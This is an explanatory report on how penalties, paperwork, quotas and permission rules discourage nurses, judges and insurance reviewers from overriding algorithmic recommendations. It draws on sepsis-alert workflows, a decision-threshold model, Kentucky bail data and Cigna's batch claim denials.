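# The professional and career costs of overriding an AI recommendation at work

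## What an override is and why it costs the person who makes it

Many employers now give staff software that proposes a decision, which a person then accepts or rejects. A hospital program flags a patient as likely to have a dangerous infection, and a nurse decides whether to start the tests. A scoring tool proposes releasing a defendant before trial, and a judge decides whether to sign the order. Employers and lawmakers keep a person in the process partly because the software makes mistakes and the person may have information the software lacks, such as how the patient looks or what the defendant said in court. That safeguard depends on the person's willingness to reject a proposal, and rejecting one can bring extra work, a reprimand or blame for a bad outcome.

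An *AI recommendation* is a decision proposed by an AI system or other algorithm, which a person must accept or reject. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) points out that a recommendation adds a judgement about what to do to a prediction, so the same estimated risk of a missed court date can come with advice to release or to detain. An *override* is a decision a person makes in their job that departs from the AI recommendation. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a health care bill from Senators Markey and Blumenthal, has nearly the same definition, "making a decision contrary to such output". *Override authority* is the formal right to override, which a law or an employer may grant. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that people override, and *adherence* is the extent to which decisions match the recommendations.

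Many of the detailed accounts come from hospitals, but the same arrangement exists in other workplaces. Insurers employ reviewers who decide whether a health plan will pay for a treatment, and the Senate bill covers those reviewers along with nurses and doctors. Albright gives examples from courts, lending and immigration detention. Software can recommend that a loan officer reject an applicant, and US immigration officers have received recommendations to release people from detention. AIhub describes how child-welfare calls are screened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a social worker decides which calls to investigate. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) notes that employers also use software to screen résumés.

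### One alert, two paths

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment matters a great deal. Many hospitals therefore use software to monitor patients' charts for signs of it. This software is a type of *clinical decision support system*, which gives health workers alerts, scores or recommendations about a patient. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the system at Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana, in enough detail to follow each click.

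For example, a nurse on an ordinary ward might be caring for a patient with leukaemia when a sepsis alert opens in the chart, orange for high risk or red for very high, with the abnormal readings highlighted. The nurse thinks the leukaemia explains the readings. The form has three questions in a fixed order: whether the symptoms suggest an infection, whether the patient has at least two of the listed signs, and whether any organ is failing for a reason other than a chronic condition.

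Three yes answers bring up a prompt to start the sepsis protocol. The nurse can then order a blood test for lactate, check vital signs more often and start a timer that the whole care team can see. These steps also create work for other people. *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen* describes a hospital where nurses run the screen themselves. After a positive result, the nurse notifies the responsible physician and draws blood for lactate and cultures, but cannot start antibiotics until the physician orders them.

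Saying no is quicker, at least on the screen. At Ochsner, a single "no" silences the alert for 24 hours. A nurse who has answered yes three times and still does not want the protocol picks a reason from a short list, and only "other" requires a written comment. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler form used in the emergency departments at UC San Diego. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already in progress, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. If the nurse chooses the last answer, the alert offers a chat window. The first answer silences the alert for eight hours, and the other two silence it for twelve.

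In some places, agreeing with a recommendation takes longer than overriding it. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where an automated alert led to a second screen by the bedside nurse, and a high enough score on that screen led to a team meeting at the bedside. In one group of patients, 895 alerts led to 503 completed nurse screens, and only 40 of those scored high enough for the meeting.

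Forms like these also make override rates hard to interpret. Over six months at 14 Ochsner sites, staff answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients and did not start the protocol for 192 of them. For 182 of those 192, the stated reason was that the patient was already receiving appropriate care. The apparent override rate of 81 percent therefore consists mostly of cases in which the nurse and the software agreed about the illness, but the form arrived after care had begun.

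If the clicks take this little effort, most of the difficulty must lie in dealing with other people. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes the case of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, who was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Hart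 had no form to fill in, but he had to openly refuse a colleague's instruction during an emergency, and he was lucky that a doctor was close enough to hear.

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento and a union representative, followed an alert that she believed was wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises the account she gave to the Wall Street Journal. The alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and she was sure that the software had failed to allow for his leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she needed a physician's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, which put the patient at risk of infection and could add to his bill. The test was negative. The medical center disputes her reading of the rules. It says that such protocols are recommendations, and that nurses face no discipline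 for an override "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care". Even if the hospital is right, the patient had a needless blood draw because Beebe expected that she could be disciplined for a mistaken override.

Other consequences come days later. *Quality assurance in severe sepsis* describes a large British teaching hospital that audited the care of sepsis patients before they reached intensive care. The hospital measured delays from when a patient first met the criteria. It emailed a traffic-light report to the senior doctor and others involved, including junior doctors and nurses, usually aiming to send it within a week. The audit did not concern AI, but a nurse who had dismissed a correct alert would see the delay in a report like this, and so would colleagues.

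Hospitals have good reason to dislike careless dismissals. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 9.5 percent of sepsis patients died in hospital after the San Diego alert went live, compared with an expected 11.4 percent without it. (They compared patients before and after the launch, without random assignment, and only one of the two sites showed a significant fall.) They also modelled that an 80-year-old man with sepsis and a typical history had an expected wait for antibiotics of 14.5 hours if the nurse had answered that no infection was suspected, and 7.7 hours if the nurse had promised to call the doctor. But earlier work had found that only about 20 percent of alerts were correct at the threshold the hospital chose. The nurse therefore knows that an alert is probably false, but also that dismissing a true one could be disastrous.

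### Four costs and who bears them

The most common loss is time, because someone who disagrees has to re-examine the case, find whoever else needs to know and explain the objection. This burden falls first on the employee, especially where the employer measures speed. Call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente complained of pressure from such measurement in The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). Other patients bear some of the burden too, because a nurse who is on the phone about one patient is away from the others.

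The employee also has to write a comment or get permission from a supervisor or doctor, who has to stop and answer. MeriTalk reported that Senator Markey, introducing the bill, spoke of nurses who need the permission of a supervisor "three floors away". In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24 percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, 17 percent said they could override the software, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed a physician's or supervisor's permission. These percentages are only a rough guide to how common such rules are, because the union campaigns on the issue and the group is about 250 people. In some workplaces nobody seems to know who has the authority to override. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a composite nurse, based on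 the experiences of real nurses, who spends a week failing to find anyone able to override the software that sets her shifts.

An *adherence target* is a performance goal for how closely an employee's decisions match the recommendations. Discipline for missing the target does not depend on any single case, and someone who overrides often will miss it even if every override was correct. Only the employee bears the loss, which can be much milder than dismissal. The Senate bill's list of adverse employment actions includes a more burdensome schedule, a denied raise and a bad performance review.

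Finally, an employee who overrides a recommendation can be blamed, but only if the override proves wrong. The patient suffers the physical harm, and an employer may share the bill if the case reaches court, but the employee is on record as having dismissed a warning. Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance about who is responsible when a tool errs. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) builds its model around a *deviation penalty*, the extra personal loss a person suffers for being wrong after rejecting a recommendation rather than after following it.

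An employee who overrides a recommendation gets little of the benefit. If Beebe had refused and been right, her patient would have avoided the needle, the infection risk and the charge, and the hospital would have saved a test. Beebe would have avoided the moral distress she described at doing what she thought was wrong, but she would have had to obtain the approval and risk discipline. A loan officer who correctly overrides a recommendation to reject is in much the same position. The applicant gets the loan and the bank gets a reliable customer, but the officer has to justify an exception and, if the borrower defaults after all, explain the decision. An employee who considers only their own interests will therefore accept some recommendations that the patient, the applicant and even the employer would want overridden.

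### Belief, inattention and costly disagreement

People also accept wrong recommendations for reasons other than the consequences of refusing. Three nurses might receive the same false sepsis alert for a leukaemia patient and all draw blood. One believes the software. Another is busy and doesn't compare the alert with the chart. The third, like Beebe, is confident that the alert is wrong but complies because the professional consequences of refusing would be too serious.

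*Automation bias* covers both the nurse who believes the machine and the nurse who does not check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and attributes it both to people seeing the machine as superior and to their missing signs of an error. It can lead a person to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem because no alert appeared. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

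The professional and career costs of overriding affect the third nurse, and the usual remedies for automation bias do little for someone in that position. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to enable human overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Beebe was already aware of this tendency, so she would have learned nothing new from a warning about it. A clear promise that she could refuse without a doctor's approval might have changed what she did.

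The distinction between the groups can become less clear over time. Clinicians quoted in the same newspaper report warned that staff who are penalised for overriding will come to rely more on the software. That is plausible, because staff have little reason to look for errors they don't feel free to act on.

An employer cannot use its records to tell the three nurses apart, because each log contains an alert, an acceptance and a blood draw. Rambachan describes the general problem in a study of human prediction errors. A researcher sees what someone chose, but not what they privately knew or how they weighed one mistake against another. The outcome is often missing too, since nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Rambachan shows that, without further assumptions, almost any pattern of choices is consistent with a decision maker who predicts accurately and has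 unusual preferences or good private information. A low override rate is similarly ambiguous, since it may mean that the software is excellent, that the staff have stopped checking it, or that they are afraid to disagree.

To tell whether people follow a recommendation because they believe it or because they fear the consequences of disagreeing, a researcher needs a case where those consequences change but the information doesn't. Such cases are rare because agencies often introduce a prediction and a recommendation together. Albright found one in Kentucky, where judges already had a risk level for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, but Albright found a large rise in lenient decisions, even after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. This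 suggests that judges did not use the recommendations only to improve their predictions. Albright argues that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, because whoever had designed the advice would now take some of the blame for a bad release.

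## How a penalty for wrong disagreement changes decisions

A recommendation that shifts blame from one person to another can change what people decide even when it contains no new information. McLaughlin and Spiess work out how large that change could be. In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as a doctor ordering a test or sending the patient home, or a judge detaining a defendant or releasing them. Each action can be wrong in one way. The doctor may test a healthy patient or send home a sick one.

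Needless caution causes a loss, c_I, and a risky action that goes badly causes a usually larger loss, c_II. The doctor and the hospital agree on the size of both losses, but only the doctor bears the deviation penalty. This penalty is D_I for ordering a needless test after the system recommended sending the patient home, and D_II for sending a sick patient home after it recommended the test. The doctor faces no penalty for an override that turns out to be right.

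### Three thresholds

A *decision threshold* is the estimated risk at which a person switches from one decision to the other. Suppose the doctor puts the probability of illness at p. On average, sending the patient home costs p × c_II and testing costs (1 − p) × c_I. Without a penalty, the doctor should therefore send the patient home whenever p is below

c_I / (c_I + c_II).

After a recommendation to test, a missed illness costs the doctor c_II + D_II, and the threshold falls to

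c_I / (c_I + c_II + D_II).

After a recommendation to send the patient home, it is the needless test that costs more, and the threshold rises to

(c_I + D_I) / (c_I + c_II + D_I).

As an invented example, suppose a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless test, so c_I is 1 and c_II is 4, and suppose D_I is 1 and D_II is 5. The three thresholds are then 20 percent, 10 percent and 33 percent.

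A doctor who has seen a recommendation to test, and has taken it into account as evidence, may still put the risk at only 15 percent. Sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4, or 0.6, and the test has an expected loss of 0.85, so the patient should go home. But the penalty raises the doctor's own expected loss from sending the patient home to 0.15 × 9, or 1.35, so the doctor orders the test. The doctor has judged the risk correctly and knows that the test isn't worthwhile. At any final estimate between 10 and 33 percent, this doctor does whatever the system recommends.

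D_II is larger than D_I in the example because institutions seldom treat the two mistakes alike. McLaughlin and Spiess note that an insurer may object to an unnecessary test, but a missed diagnosis can lead to a malpractice suit. Some cautious mistakes are never discovered, because nobody sees how a rejected job applicant would have performed.

The penalty can come from a doctor's own aversion to losses rather than from an employer or a court. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive it from prospect theory, in which people measure outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point and losses count double, D_I equals c_I and D_II equals c_II. With the earlier values of c_I and c_II, the thresholds would be 11 and 33 percent, almost the same as in the example. Some doctors might therefore remain reluctant to override even if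 their hospital credibly promised never to punish them for it.

### Adding a fixed cost

Writing a reason or phoning a supervisor takes effort whether or not the override is right. McLaughlin and Spiess briefly consider a fixed cost like this on its own but don't combine it with the deviation penalty, so the thresholds here extend their model. If every override has a fixed cost k for the doctor, the threshold becomes (c_I − k) / (c_I + c_II + D_II) after a recommendation to test and (c_I + D_I + k) / (c_I + c_II + D_I) after a recommendation to send the patient home.

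| Personal cost of overriding | Doctor rejects "test" if the risk is below | Doctor rejects "send home" if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Penalty for wrong overrides (D_I = 1, D_II = 5) | 10% | 33% |
| Fixed cost on every override (k = 0.5) | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 5% | 42% |

The penalty and the fixed cost have almost the same effect in this table, but they differ when the doctor is certain. A doctor who knows the patient is healthy has no reason to fear a penalty for being wrong, but still has to fill in the form, and will order a test they know is useless if k is 1 or more. Beebe, the Sacramento nurse who drew blood from a leukaemia patient, believed she faced both a penalty and a fixed cost. The more certain she was that the alert was wrong, the less the threat of discipline should have mattered to her, but she would still have needed a physician's approval.

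### Lost knowledge

Suppose an AI recommends the same test for two patients, and after examining them the doctor puts the risk at 12 percent for one and 30 percent for the other. Without a penalty, the doctor sends the first patient home and tests the second. With the penalty from the example, the doctor tests both, so the examination doesn't change either decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess measure the damage in a simple example. Each patient has two random numbers between 0 and 1, and is ill if they add up to 1 or more. The doctor sees one number and the software sees the other. The software recommends a test when its number is above one half. With c_I at 1 and c_II at 4, the expected loss per patient, not counting any penalty the doctor suffers, is 0.40 when the doctor works alone. The recommendations cut this to 0.20 if the doctor faces no penalty or fixed cost for overriding. The penalties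 in the table raise it to about 0.22, and adding the fixed cost raises it to 0.24.

Moderate penalties therefore remove some of the software's benefit but leave most of it. If an extreme penalty made the doctor obey every recommendation, the expected loss would be 0.625, and the patients would be better off without the software. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can happen more generally. The damage tends to be greatest in hard cases, where the doctor has a substantial chance of being wrong whatever they do.

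### Changing or withholding the recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess take the penalty as given and ask how a designer could reduce the harm. Their first answer is to make a recommendation less often if people are afraid to reject it. If doctors hardly dare to override "test", the software should recommend a test only at a somewhat higher risk. They prove that this is the right direction to move the cut-off for small penalties, under some technical conditions. But the gain can be tiny. In the two-number example, even the best cut-off reduces the expected loss by less than 0.001.

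Withholding the recommendation in uncertain cases helps more. The software can answer "don't know" when its own number is in the middle of the range, and the doctor then decides without a recommendation to defy. With the best cut-offs and the penalties from the example, this lowers the expected loss from about 0.22 to 0.14. Most of that gain comes from the extra information that a third possible message provides, since the loss would fall from 0.20 to 0.13 even for a doctor who faced no penalty.

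Many systems display a risk score instead of a recommendation, and users may read a high score as advice to act. To withhold advice in borderline cases, the designer has to hide the score, which also removes information. If a doctor faces no penalty, hiding the score could only make decisions worse. McLaughlin and Spiess show that with a penalty, hiding a narrow band of scores near the cut-off can do more good than harm. But a hospital might find it awkward to explain to a patient's family why it had calculated a risk score and hidden it.

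Researchers have done some testing of this idea. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) cite a team that trained a sepsis algorithm to answer "I don't know". They also describe their own online experiment, in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from a randomly assigned algorithm. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. They outperformed both unassisted participants and the best algorithm alone. The experiment supports designing advice around what people already know, but because nobody's job was at stake, it provides little evidence about whether withholding advice relieves a fear of punishment. The paper also cites work by Noti and Chen, who found that people relied more heavily on advice when they received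 it only some of the time. That could partly defeat the purpose of withholding advice in a workplace where staff already defer too much.

### Assumptions behind the model

The model assumes that the doctor knows how reliable the software is and combines its advice correctly with their own observations. Real users may not know how reliable it is or how to weigh its advice against what they observe. The model also covers only a single decision, so it leaves out *career concerns*, the way people's choices are influenced by how employers will judge their ability from those choices. It assumes the size of the penalty, although studies of mock jurors offer some separate evidence that the penalty exists.

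The assumption that matters most for policy is that the doctor and the hospital agree about c_I and c_II. If they don't, a penalty can help, as McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge, and this is an employer's best argument for discouraging overrides. For example, a doctor who cares too little about missed infections may send home patients who should have the test. Fear of overriding the system would push that doctor towards the decision the hospital wants, although it would still keep the doctor from using some useful knowledge.

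### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Albright's study of Kentucky judges tests the central idea on real bail decisions. The judges usually make the first decision over the phone. Within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer interviews them, adds up points from 12 yes-or-no questions and calls a judge, who decides within minutes. A pending case adds seven points and a previous felony conviction adds one. A total of up to 5 is low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge hears the risk level but not the points.

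The judge can release the defendant without requiring money, set a bail amount, or order detention. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who cannot raise the money usually stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who was arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If White would have come to court and stayed out of trouble if released, those 83 days are an example of c_I.

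House Bill 463, the law that added the recommendation against money bail, took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in Kentucky's jail and prison population. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk and so qualified for the recommendation, but before the law, judges released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of cases. A judge who disagreed had to give the officer a reason, but a few words, such as "flight risk", were enough. The fixed cost k was therefore close to zero, so paperwork can explain very little of what happened next.

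Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She left out offences for which the same law told police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that change would have altered the mix of cases. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, among low- and moderate-risk defendants. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

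A second comparison covers defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with a score of 13 got the lenient recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their risk was nearly the same. After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Part of that gap existed before the law, because judges already heard the words "moderate" and "high", and because defendants above the line more often had a felony conviction. Albright put the earlier gap at 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40 percent on a base rate of 16 percent.

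The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before, so the recommendation might not explain the whole change. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in leniency there grew only from 7.9 to 9.9 points, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the high-risk line. Leniency also rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent, for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low risk without a score.

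The evidence for an effect is good, but Albright has less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimate of the earlier gap at the high-risk line is imprecise.

### Cover for a bad release

The reason for the change is less certain. Albright's explanation is that the legislature would share the blame for a bad release, which differs slightly from a deviation penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess add a loss for a mistake made against advice, whereas Albright reduces the loss for a mistake made in line with it. The two can produce identical decisions. With the earlier numbers, if shared blame halves c_II from 4 to 2, the threshold for release rises from 20 to 33 percent, as it does with a D_I of 1.

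Reputational cover is the more plausible explanation in Kentucky. A judge who ignored the recommendation and set unaffordable bail was unlikely to suffer for it, because nobody could prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved well outside. But Albright infers the cover from judges' decisions and has no direct record of who was blamed for bad releases. Some judges may have accepted that the legislature was entitled to decide how lenient bail should be. One of Albright's abstracts attributes the effect to "reputational cover", while another refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

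The anecdotes she collects do fit the idea of shifting blame. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with his risk assessment. This case is closer to D_II, since the complaint was partly that someone had disregarded a warning.

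Many judges overrode the recommendations despite whatever protection the law offered for following them. Albright's figures imply that they still set money bail or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise. *Roadblock to Reform*, by the American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal group, found tremendous variation in how closely individual judges followed the recommendations. It reported that full adherence would have raised the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the actual rise was 4 points. That is much smaller than Albright's 15 points because it counts everyone who got out of jail, including those who paid bail, and some of the people whom judges now released without money bail would presumably have paid it before.

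The model can explain why judges resisted so much. They could reject lenient advice in a few words, and the resulting mistakes were almost invisible, so a judge worried about the next election had little to lose by being strict.

### Recommendations to detain

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) comes closer to showing whether judges are afraid to release someone against a warning than evidence from Kentucky, where the law never recommended detention. It studies bail judges who face competitive partisan elections, when a notorious release could do the most damage to their careers. The data cover 38,953 cases and 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019, and 17 of the judges were up for re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of the cases, and judges released the defendant anyway in about two thirds of those.

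Just before an election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Judges' knowledge of defendants doesn't rise and fall with elections, so the change must come mainly from the consequences of a decision. The rate at which defendants missed court or were rearrested barely changed, so the public benefited little. A larger D_II would produce this pattern, but an election also makes every bad release riskier for the judge, including one that the algorithm recommended. The result supports the broader claim that scrutiny makes judges more cautious, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty for disagreement.

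Studies in other settings find strong effects but don't identify the motive any better. Albright describes a study by David Hausman of US immigration officers, whose release rates fell by half after their agency removed recommendations to release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall the missing recommendations caused. An older study of sentencing guidelines avoids that problem by examining cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. These errors affected the sentences judges imposed, even though they contained no information about the offenders. But the judges may have trusted the figures without checking them, which would be automation bias rather than fear.

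People can also decide first and then use the AI recommendation to justify their decision. In the criminal courts studied in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. In the court's records, such a decision would look as if the judge had followed the recommendation, even though the judge wasn't deferring to the score.

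## The time, paperwork and permission an override requires

A Kentucky judge could override a recommendation to release a defendant by saying "flight risk" to an officer who was already on the phone. Many employees have to do far more. Accepting a recommendation may take one click because the software has already filled in the decision and perhaps its wording. To override it, an employee has to open the file, look for what the software missed, type a reason and possibly call a supervisor, and the case stays in the queue until someone answers. If the employer sends overrides to a second reviewer, the case can come back with questions days later.

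Some of this effort is unavoidable, since nobody can responsibly dismiss a warning about a patient without looking at the patient. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half of the alerts are false, and each check takes a nurse away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions. Under that policy, though, the nurse has to make the check whether or not they end up agreeing with the alert. Overriding takes more effort than accepting when an employee must look before rejecting a recommendation but can accept it without looking, and every form or phone call required only for rejections widens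 the gap.

### What a quota does to overrides

Suppose an insurance reviewer has 150 cases to clear in an eight-hour shift, and accepting a recommendation takes 2 minutes while overriding one takes 15. Accepting every recommendation would take five hours. If the reviewer overrides 10 percent, the 135 acceptances would take 270 minutes and the 15 overrides would take 225, about 45 percent of the 495-minute total. The reviewer would finish 15 minutes late, even without taking a break.

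The quota therefore limits the override rate, even if the employer never intended it to. Each override takes 13 minutes longer than an acceptance, so the limit depends on how much time the reviewer would have left after accepting everything.

| Cases per shift | Minutes left after accepting everything | Overrides that fit into the shift | Highest possible override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 280 | 21 | 21% |
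| 150 | 180 | 13 | 9% |
| 200 | 80 | 6 | 3% |
| 240 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose the software is wrong in a tenth of cases and the reviewer can spot every error within the first two minutes of each case. With 150 cases, the reviewer has time to correct 13 of the 15 errors and must knowingly let two through. With 200 cases, the reviewer has time to correct only six of the 20 errors.

Under a quota, the burden of an override also depends on when it happens, unlike the fixed cost k in the earlier model. The first 13 overrides in a 150-case shift only use up spare time, but the fourteenth makes the reviewer late. A claimant whose file comes up at four in the afternoon could get less scrutiny than one whose file comes up at nine in the morning, or the reviewer might save the spare time for the worst mistakes and leave smaller ones uncorrected.

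An employer that sets no quota but compares people's output creates much the same pressure. In a full shift, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation clears 240 cases, and one who overrides a tenth of them clears 145. A manager who sees only those two numbers will think the second reviewer is 40 percent less productive.

### Time limits on calls and claims

Seven current and former nurses on Kaiser Permanente's advice lines told The Markup that anyone who spends more than 15 minutes on a call routinely faces criticism from managers or a performance meeting, and that call time counts towards a monthly score (*Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse*, 2026). Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse and union steward, once stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man because she had to wait for the police to reach him, knowing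 the call would throw off her average for weeks. She has accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers' only complaint about a call was its length, though she hasn't seen anyone lose their job over it.

Kaiser says it does not use average call time to assess staff or enforce limits on calls. The nurses' union was starting contract negotiations in which AI was a likely issue, so both sides had an interest in how the public saw the dispute. A 2024 public records request found no patient complaints to the state regulator about Kaiser's call times, but the nurses seldom learn what happens to callers after a call ends, so it is unclear whether short calls have harmed anyone.

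A limit on call length affects every long call, such as those through an interpreter, which often take 30 minutes or more, even when the nurse agrees with the software. But it is a particular problem for a nurse who suspects that the standard advice is wrong for a caller, because the obvious next step is to ask more questions. Pa Vue, another Kaiser nurse and union representative, recalled losing points for repeating advice to a patient who had unusual symptoms and possible heart trouble. She has also seen nurses get lower scores for going against the software itself, though that is closer to an adherence target than a time limit. Nurses used to have about ten minutes after a call to finish their notes. They now say they typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy, which leaves very little time to write down why they departed from the usual advice.

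Doctors at the US insurer Cigna denied claims too quickly to have properly reviewed them. Internal documents obtained by ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum show that they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software they used, PXDX, was more than a decade old and fairly simple. It compared each test or procedure with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year.

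To override the software, a doctor would have had to open the patient's file and find a reason to pay. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each file would take 25,000 hours. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that manual reviews would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna's estimates for one test suggest that reviewing the files carefully would have cost the company more than the denials saved. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and expected this to produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, whereas former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars.

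Much of the work of correcting mistakes therefore fell to patients. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a $350 bill for a blood test that Cigna called medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed and lost, then asked for an external review. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal a PXDX denial.

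Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also disputed that PXDX was a way for doctors to deny claims without examining them, and pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment. But former Cigna doctors confirmed that the scorecard figures were denials, and there were too many for individual reviews to be plausible.

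The scorecards measure speed, not what happened to doctors who slowed down. A later ProPublica article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, gives the account of one former Cigna medical director, named Day. She took time over her cases and cleared fewer than many of her peers. The recommendations she reviewed came from nurses rather than software, but agreeing was quick because the nurse had already written the denial. A doctor could paste in the text and move on, which people in the company called "click and close". A doctor who wanted to approve the claim would presumably have had to write something new. Cigna said that its doctors may not "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation.

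### Finding someone who can say yes

An employee who needs permission depends on someone else being available and willing to give it. Beebe, the Sacramento nurse, believed she needed a physician's approval to skip a blood draw but nobody's approval to do it. Protocols can easily produce this arrangement, because the hospital has authorised the standard response in advance and only skipping it requires a new decision. To skip it, the nurse has to find a doctor, summarise the case and wait. The doctor, who may not have seen the patient that day, then has to decide whether to take responsibility for ignoring the alert. It is usually safer for the doctor to tell the nurse to do the test.

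Permission can also protect the person who asks for it, because someone more senior shares the blame or takes all of it. In the model, a permission rule lowers the deviation penalty but adds a fixed cost, and the two can easily cancel out. In the earlier example, the penalty alone and the fixed cost alone had the same effect on a doctor whom the system advised to order a test. If a hospital removed the penalty but required approval that added the same fixed cost, the doctor would still order the test in the same cases. The rule would help only if approval were quick, for example because a doctor on the ward was assigned to answer such requests.

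The union survey described earlier gives only a rough idea of how many nurses face rules like these. In a separate survey of more than 2,300 of its members between January and March 2024, National Nurses United asked whether nurses could change automated results. Among nurses in hospitals that use devices to capture images and sound and produce pain scores or assess wounds, 29 percent said they could not. Where software scored a patient's risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40 percent said they could not change the score.

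A nurse who can't edit a score may still be free to act against it, so these figures don't show how many nurses lack override authority. But an uncorrected score can affect other people's decisions. Half of the respondents said their employer used software to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need, and 69 percent of those nurses said the estimates did not match their own assessments. If a hospital sets staffing by such an estimate and nobody on the ward can correct it, the next shift may have too few nurses even if the staff know the estimate is wrong.

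The union has an interest in these results. It published them alongside a call for an immediate pause on AI in health care, while its affiliates were bargaining with employers over the technology. Chris Mills Rodrigo, writing for Tech Policy Press, notes that the union took up the issue of AI earlier than other US unions and has been more critical of it. It wants hospitals to address nursing shortages by hiring more nurses instead of buying technology. Members who were unhappy with the software may also have been more likely to respond. The survey is reasonable evidence that some nurses cannot correct their software, but the true percentages could be considerably lower than those reported.

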